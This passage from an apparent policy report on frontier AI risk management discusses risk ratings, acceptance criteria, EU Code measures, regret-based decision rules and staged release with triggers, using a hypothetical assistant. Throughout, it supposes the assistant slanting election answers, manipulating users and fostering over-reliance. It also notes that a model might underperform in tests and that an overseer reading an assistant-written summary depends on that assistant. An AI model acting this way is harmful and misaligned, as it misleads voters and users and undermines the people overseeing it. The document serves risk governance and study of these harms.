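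An earlier review shows that a reviewer can agree with a risk rating without accepting the case for it. Anthropic's February 2026 report had rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR (2026) agreed, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. Part of that evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence of the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. Separate scales could easily have shown this, with the likelihood rated very low and the evidence in the report rated limited.

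Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the problem extends beyond any one company. AI developers don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute, so it may be too early to talk about audits. An auditor can check that a company followed its procedure for rating a risk "low", but would struggle to check whether the rating is correct.

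### Yellow for persuasion

Colour ratings can be more informative than words if each colour requires a specific action. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) divides models into three zones. Green models are suitable for routine release with continuous monitoring. Yellow models need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For red models, the developer should suspend development, release or both. The lab also sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" where the risk becomes intolerable.

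It examined 18 models and found none in the red zone. For cyberattacks, all the models it tested were green. For persuasion and manipulation, most were yellow.

The models received yellow ratings because they could effectively influence people. The lab's summary treats a significant shift of opinion as a sign of successful "persuasion and manipulation", so it has the same weakness as other efficacy tests, which is that it also counts shifts caused by good arguments. The slanted cards in Google DeepMind's study showed that such shifts don't require AI.

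To be rated green, these models would probably have had to be bad at changing people's minds. A developer could achieve that by making its model worse at explaining things, which few users would want. Developers would have a better target if the rating also counted manipulative tactics.

The boundary with red is the more important one, and the colour doesn't show how close a yellow model is to it. An update to the assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), found that newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than the previous generation. A model that was already yellow could become several times as persuasive and remain yellow. The update tested persuasion by having models try to change other models' opinions, so inferring the effect on human voters from the score involves another uncertain step.

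The duties attached to the colour are also hard to enforce. Of the 18 models in the first assessment, 13 were open-source. Once people have downloaded such a model, nobody can give it the controlled release that a yellow rating requires.

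## Deciding on release when the probability is unknown

To decide whether to release a product, a developer needs more than a careful risk rating. It also needs an acceptance criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether a risk is tolerable. The developer of the example assistant could set a probability limit or a capability threshold, compare the new version with models already in use, reduce the risk as far as is practicable, or be more cautious about irreversible harms. These rules differ mostly in what the developer must know to apply them.

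### Probability limits and capability thresholds

Older industries often use a probability limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites US aviation, where a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

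Engineers can defend figures like these because they have failure rates for the parts. The assistant's developer has no such data, and its range for the voting guide extends from below to above the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year. A company that wants to release will be tempted to use the low end of that range.

A developer can also avoid the problem by never stating a limit on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because a company that promises to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level can decide later what those words mean.

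Most AI companies base release decisions on capability thresholds rather than the probability of harm, because they can test a model's capabilities before release. But these thresholds leave out everything else that determines the harm. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), companies often fail to specify whether they mean the model alone or the model used by a person, and whether that person is a novice or an expert. The user's skill matters because a professional campaigner, for example, would probably win more votes with a persuasive model than a novice would.

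Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, points out that capability can be a misleading proxy for risk. A very capable model may pose little risk, and a weaker one may be dangerous because of how it tends to behave or how many people use it. Vanschoren suggests combining capability thresholds with tests of harmful behaviour, but says that testing for manipulation is at an early stage.

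### Comparison with models already in use

The developer could instead ask whether the new version is worse than what people already have. This is much easier, because the developer only has to run the same tests on both models and doesn't need the absolute probability of any harm. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art.

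AI companies sometimes use a less demanding standard, which is how risky their models are compared with competitors' models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies had policies that referred to this comparison, explicitly or implicitly. The reasoning is that if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, strong safeguards on a company's own model protect hardly anyone. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it can relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

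The reasoning could be right for deliberate misuse, but only if the campaign group knows about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. It is wrong for accidental harm. A rival's chatbot that slants its answers on rent control affects the rival's users, and if the assistant's developer then drops its own safeguards, another 10 million people may get slanted answers.

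OpenAI's policy allows the company to relax its safeguards only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the competitor. But Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can check these conditions, because competitors don't reveal all their safeguards.

The choice of baseline matters even when the measurements are good. Google defines its manipulation threshold relative to a world without generative AI, but when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can already do. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that comparing a model with existing ones can make each new model look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

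Suppose the developer releases four versions of the assistant a year and allows each one to manipulate users at most 20% more often than the previous version. After three years, the rate could be almost nine times the original (1.2¹² ≈ 8.9), even though every release met the limit.

The EU Code allows a lighter assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through a full assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared. A model that was already on the market need not have been assessed, but the company must still know it well.

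A fixed baseline would stop the drift. The developer could compare every version with the same slanted leaflet, or with the same chatbot from 2023, and limit the total increase over that baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating such increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also warns against including competitors' expected models in the baseline, because each company could then justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

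### Reduction as far as reasonably practicable

British safety regulation relies on the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Feakins and colleagues explain that whoever is responsible for a risk may go ahead once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The developer needs a list of possible safeguards, with the cost and likely effect of each, but often doesn't need an overall probability of harm.

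The assistant has about 255,000 conversations a week about elections or voting. An automatic second check at one cent per conversation would cost about $133,000 a year. Hardly anyone would call that grossly disproportionate for a product with 10 million users, whatever the chance of a stolen election. Paying people $2 to read each conversation would cost about $26.5 million a year, so the developer would want to know how much slant the readers would catch that the software misses.

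Requiring a company to do everything practicable can still leave an intolerable risk, so British nuclear regulators also set an upper limit on risk. It is also hard to weigh a safeguard's cost against its benefit, because the company knows the cost but nobody knows how much harm the safeguard would prevent.

Feakins and colleagues offer ALARP as a way to handle deployments that might end humanity. The severity of that harm appears to be infinite, so multiplying it by even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. I don't think ALARP can solve this problem by itself.

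If the severity were infinite, no safeguard could be grossly disproportionate, so the principle helps only someone who has already put a finite value on the loss.

### Precaution weighted by irreversibility

The last rule is to demand more caution where a mistake would be harder to undo. Samwald and colleagues list irreversibility among the features that contribute to a systemic risk, and describe it as changes that need "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". To apply this rule, the developer has to find out how long a harm would take to reverse and who would reverse it, which is often easier than estimating how likely the harm is.

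The developer could release the cooking advice at once, because a slanted recipe does no lasting damage. It could delay voting advice until after the next election, since a slanted answer about a candidate may affect who governs for the next four years. A ministry that has dismissed the staff who read its letters might need several years to hire and train replacements, so the developer could sell only to ministries that keep enough trained staff to manage without the product.

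Taken too far, a rule against releasing products that could cause irreversible harm forbids everything, because almost any product could do so in some imaginable case. Withholding an AI assistant could also cause irreversible harm, if it would have told someone to see a doctor in time. The rule can also miss slow harms. If a ministry cuts two members of staff a month, it could reverse each month's cuts fairly easily, so a monthly review might never find an irreversible step, even though the ministry could not easily reverse three years of cuts.

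### What Measure 4.1 requires

Under Measure 4.1 of the EU Code, a company must explain in advance how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. The standard method is to define tiers of risk. The tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. A company may use other criteria where tiers aren't suitable, but not for the four risks that the Code requires every company to assess.

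Manipulation is one of the four risks, so it needs a measurable tier, even though nobody has a good one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that follow the Code, defines its cyberattack tier as the ability to solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. For manipulation, the template has only a placeholder where a measurable tier should go.

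The developer could complete the definition with "moves opinions by more than 15 percentage points in one conversation". That is measurable, but it would exclude an unpersuasive assistant that slants millions of answers. The Code lets a company include the model's tendencies in the definition, but only alongside its capabilities.

If the developer decides that loss of autonomy or gradual disempowerment is a systemic risk, it has more freedom. It could adopt a reversibility rule, such as barring ministries from using the assistant for any work the ministry couldn't take back within a month.

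The company must also leave a safety margin for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a trial finds that the assistant moves opinions by 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 11. If the company takes the upper end, adds 20% for improvements after release and then another 20% in case the model underperformed during the test, the estimate rises to 15.8 points (11 × 1.2 × 1.2). That puts the assistant in the 15-point tier, even though the whole confidence interval was well below it.

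The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies' own policies differ in their tiers, their testing frequency, and the buffer they leave between a test result and a threshold.

If a risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, Measure 4.2 requires the company to restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again before it proceeds. The company must also justify why its criteria keep the *overall* systemic risk acceptable, which is hard if four separate risks each only just pass. The company still chooses what counts as acceptable, although the AI Office can read the justification.

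### A decision for the example assistant

Suppose the developer is choosing between releasing the new version to everyone, releasing it in stages, and holding it back for a year. It doesn't know whether the harm will prove mild or severe. It gives each outcome a loss on an invented scale:

| | Harm proves mild | Harm proves severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full release** | 0 | 100 | 75 |
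| **Staged release** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **Holding back** | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Regret is the difference between the loss from an option and the loss from the best option in the same situation. If the harm is severe, holding back has the smallest loss, 25, while full release has a loss of 100, so full release has a regret of 75. Staged release has a regret of 10 if the harm is mild and 5 if it is severe. Its largest regret is therefore 10, lower than that of either other option, so someone who wants to avoid a bad mistake without using probabilities would choose staged release.

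Even very rough probabilities can also help. If *p* is the probability that the harm is severe, the expected losses are 100*p* for full release, 10 + 20*p* for staged release and 25 for holding back. Full and staged release are equal when 80*p* = 10, so *p* = 12.5%. Staged release and holding back are equal when 20*p* = 15, so *p* = 75%. Between those values, staged release has the lowest expected loss, so an expert who says 20% and another who says 70% should both choose it.

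The method helps less when the estimates fall on both sides of a break-even point. If the three experts who gave 0.1%, 1% and 20% had been estimating the chance of severe harm in this sense, the first two should favour full release and the third staged release, but all three could at least agree not to hold the product back. Under the regret rule, the developer would still choose staged release, even if the chance of severe harm were one in a million. The rule's main defect is that the developer would then accept a certain loss of 10 to avoid an expected loss of 0.0001.

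These results depend on made-up losses. If a critic thinks severe harm would be ten times as bad, the losses become 1,000 for full release and 300 for staged release. Staged release then has the lowest expected loss only if the probability of severe harm is between about 1.4% and 5.2%, and holding back has the smallest maximum regret. Another critic might object that the loss of 25 for holding back is mostly the company's lost revenue, and that users would lose only 5. If the loss is 5, holding back has a lower loss than staged release whether the harm is mild or severe.

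The people in the meeting may think they disagree about the probability of harm when they disagree about whose losses count. Someone who sees nothing wrong with people handing over their decisions would put the severe loss near zero. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, recommends starting from a wide range of ethical and factual views and finding which combinations change the ranking of the options. The developer could ask each critic to fill in their own table, then discuss the entries that change the choice.

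### Robust decision making and its critics

With two outcomes and three options, the developer can do the calculation on paper. Robust decision making extends the idea to thousands of possible futures. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed it around 2000 for what they call deep uncertainty. Under deep uncertainty, people can list what might happen but can't agree on how likely it is. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents the method as an alternative to planning around a single best estimate of the future.

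*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early study that compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two. The study's researchers built a model of the economy and chose 1,611 plausible combinations of its uncertain inputs. They then measured each policy's regret over a range of futures, varying the five inputs that mattered most. Combining taxes and subsidies did best if both serious climate damage and certain departures from textbook economics were at least moderately likely. Finally, the researchers searched for futures in which the recommended policy would fail and used them to improve it.

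The assistant's developer could simulate many futures, varying how many users ask about elections, how much an answer sways them, how fast reliance on the assistant grows and how long a slant in its answers goes unnoticed. Suppose staged release does well in 9,000 of 10,000 futures, and in most of the other 1,000 a slant goes unnoticed for more than 12 weeks. The developer would then know to work on faster detection or a longer first stage, without having estimated the probability of harm.

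Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that the method implicitly relies on probabilities. "Nine futures in ten" is reassuring only if the futures are about equally likely. If the developer added another 10,000 variations on a scandal that nobody notices, that share would drop, even though nothing about the world had changed.

They also object to measuring success by regret, because the result can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the table above had a fourth option: hold the assistant back and pay for public defences against all manipulative chatbots. Its loss is 60 if the harm is mild, because the money is wasted, and 0 if the harm is severe, because the defences also protect people from competitors' products. Its largest regret is 60, so the developer wouldn't choose it. But it lowers the best possible loss in the severe case from 25 to 0. This raises the largest regret of staged release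 to 30, while the largest regret of holding back stays at 25, so the developer should now hold the assistant back.

Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, such as "no option that could lose more than 50". Full release fails that test and staged release passes it, whatever other options are available. They also think a fixed threshold suits catastrophes better, because people would call an uninhabitable planet a catastrophe even if they learned that nothing could have prevented it, in which case nobody's regret would be large.

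The method has no long-term track record either, because the policies it was designed for take decades to play out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes its suitability for frontier AI as largely untested. The method is probably most useful for finding where a plan fails, which a developer can do without basing the final decision on regret.

### Staged release with triggers

Staged release means starting with a limited group and expanding as evidence comes in. The EU Code gives it as an example of a safeguard. The developer might begin with 100,000 users, move to 1 million and then to all 10 million.

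Each stage has to last long enough to collect sufficient evidence. With 100,000 users, the assistant would have about 2,550 election conversations a week. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are slanted, the developer needs 30,000 conversations with no slanted answers, which takes about 12 weeks. With 1 million users, it takes just over one week. If a fixed launch date limits the first stage to two weeks, 100,000 users would produce only about 5,100 conversations, far too few to show this.

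It also has to decide beforehand what would make it stop. Otherwise it will interpret each bad result after the fact, with a growing number of customers to disappoint. A trigger needs an indicator, a level, an action and a person who has to take it:

| Indicator | Level | Action | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted answers in the audit of election conversations | More than 1 in 10,000 | Turn off voting advice within a day | Head of election safety |
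| Accounts that ask for advice on more than 20 personal decisions a month | Share rises by half since the first month | Admit no new users, and ask existing ones for their own view before advising | Head of user welfare |
| Letters a ministry answers late during its yearly week without the assistant | More than a quarter | Sell to no more ministries until this one passes | A director with no sales target |

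The levels are guesses, and critics should challenge them before the release. Naming the person who decides matters because a committee can postpone a decision without anyone refusing to make it. Google, for example, assigns the approval of external releases to "the appropriate governance function". That may be clear inside the company, but outsiders learn little from it about who decides.

Developers should also restart the process when a model gains new abilities. METR suggests running lighter tests on several occasions, including before giving a model new tools. Such tests would have helped with the web articles in the earlier safety case, because the danger arose once the assistant could search the web.

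#### Delay

Suppose heavy reliance on the assistant doubles every six months, and the developer needs three months to collect the data, one to decide and two to change the product. Reliance will have doubled by the time the change takes effect, so the trigger should be set at half the level the developer is willing to tolerate. If reliance doubles every three months, the trigger should be set at a quarter of that level.

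For elections the delay can be worse than that. An audit that finishes on Monday is no use if people voted on Sunday.

#### Gaming

People who know the indicator can improve its score without reducing the harm. The product team could train the assistant until the AI grader stops flagging its answers, or classify rent control as a housing question so that it drops out of the election audit. They could do either in good faith, because teams normally work on whatever their managers measure. To counter this, the developer could keep part of the test secret. According to Vanschoren, the safety benchmark AI Luminate mixes public and private prompts for this reason. The developer could also give outside auditors a second indicator that the product team never sees.

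Companies can also change the threshold itself. If a Google model reaches an "alert threshold" but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, Google's response may include changing the alert threshold. This is sometimes sensible, because the original threshold may have been badly chosen. But a company that can change a threshold after a model reaches it has made a much weaker commitment than one that can't. The assistant's developer could require an outsider to approve any change made after the results are in.

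#### Harms that weaken the response

Some harms make people less able or less willing to act on the trigger. Users who have stopped making their own decisions may object most strongly to any change to the assistant. A ministry without trained staff can't stop using it, however bad the indicator looks. If the person responsible for the trigger reads the data in a summary that the assistant wrote, whether they notice the problem depends on the assistant.

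Early triggers help because people can still respond. The developer can also set each stage to end on a fixed date unless someone signs to continue it, so that inaction stops the expansion. It could keep the previous version running too, so that turning off the new one doesn't leave 10 million people without a service.

These problems affect the original decision because the loss of 30 for staged release in the severe case assumed that the triggers would work. If they fail, the loss may be as high as the 100 for full release. With a 50% chance that they work, the expected loss in the severe case is 65, and staged release is the best choice only if the probability of severe harm is between about 22% and 27%, rather than between 12.5% and 75%. If the triggers have less than about a 43% chance of working, staged release never has the lowest expected loss. Under the regret rule, holding back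 is the better choice once that chance is below about 71%. A developer that chooses staged release as the moderate option, without working out whether it would notice the harm and act on it, may in effect be choosing a delayed full release.

### What each method contributes

Expert elicitation, scenarios and qualitative argument all feed into this decision, and they tend to go wrong in different ways. The entries below are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections:

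| Harm and method | What it contributes | Typical error | Effect on the estimated risk | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulation:** elicitation | The chance that a measured shift in opinion changes an election | Experts treat voters like paid volunteers | Probably too high | Have them predict the next field experiment |
| **Manipulation:** scenarios | The most uncertain step, and safeguards that block several routes | A vivid story, with other routes missing | Too high for the story, too low for the total | Estimate a shorter version, and add a term for missing routes |
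| **Manipulation:** argument | The claims that rest on tests, and those that don't | The team looks for evidence of safety | Too low | Pay outsiders to attack the case |
| **Loss of autonomy:** elicitation | Judgements about effects that outlast any trial | Experts mean different things by "loss" | Either | Ask which of ten described users have lost autonomy |
| **Loss of autonomy:** scenarios | How reliance could feed on itself | Extending the first year in a straight line | Too low if the loop is reinforcing, too high if it is balancing | Compare with the logs of long-term users |
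| **Loss of autonomy:** argument | A claim that the new version takes over no more decisions than the old one | Small increases add up over many versions | Too low | Keep the first version as the baseline |
| **Gradual disempowerment:** elicitation | The range of informed opinion | The choice of panel decides the answer | Either | Let someone else choose the panel, and report each camp separately |
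| **Gradual disempowerment:** scenarios | Things to monitor, and precautions that help in several futures | Leaving out public resistance, or feedback between institutions | Too high without resistance, too low without feedback | Ask a critic to write the opposite story |
| **Gradual disempowerment:** argument | A narrow claim, such as that a ministry can stop using the product | Readers take it as a claim about society | Too low | Put the combined effect of all models on a list of what the case leaves out |

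In all three rows about argument, the error makes the product look safer. If the board has only the developer's case, it should assume the risk is higher than it appears. The errors in the other two methods don't reliably cancel out this bias, so averaging all three methods wouldn't fix it.

### Counting each piece of evidence once

The three methods often draw on the same few studies. The eight-week experiment on covert persuasion, for example, could influence the experts, supply a number for a step in the scenario and appear as evidence in the safety argument. A board may then treat three reassuring results as independent when they rest on the same evidence.

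Suppose the developer starts with a 30% probability of severe harm, and the experiment's result is half as likely if the harm is severe as if it is mild. Counting the experiment once halves the odds and lowers the probability to about 18%. Counting it three times, once through each method, halves the odds three times and lowers the probability to about 5%. With the losses in the original table, staged release is the better choice at 18% and full release is better at 5%, so counting the same experiment three times would change the developer's decision.

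It is safer to use each method for a separate purpose. The developer takes the steps from the scenario, uses experiments and logs to estimate the probabilities of the steps they can measure, and asks experts to estimate only the rest. The developer then has to show that the steps are complete and that the evidence fits them, without adding another probability. If the experts have also given an overall probability, the developer should compare it with the probability calculated from the steps. The developer shouldn't average the two as if they were independent, because the same experts supplied much of both.

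The developer can list every study and data set, along with the experts who had read each one and the claims that depend on it. It can then redo the assessment with one item removed at a time. If removing the eight-week experiment changes the experts' answers, the scenario and the argument, the case has less support than its length suggests, and repeating that experiment may be the most useful next step.
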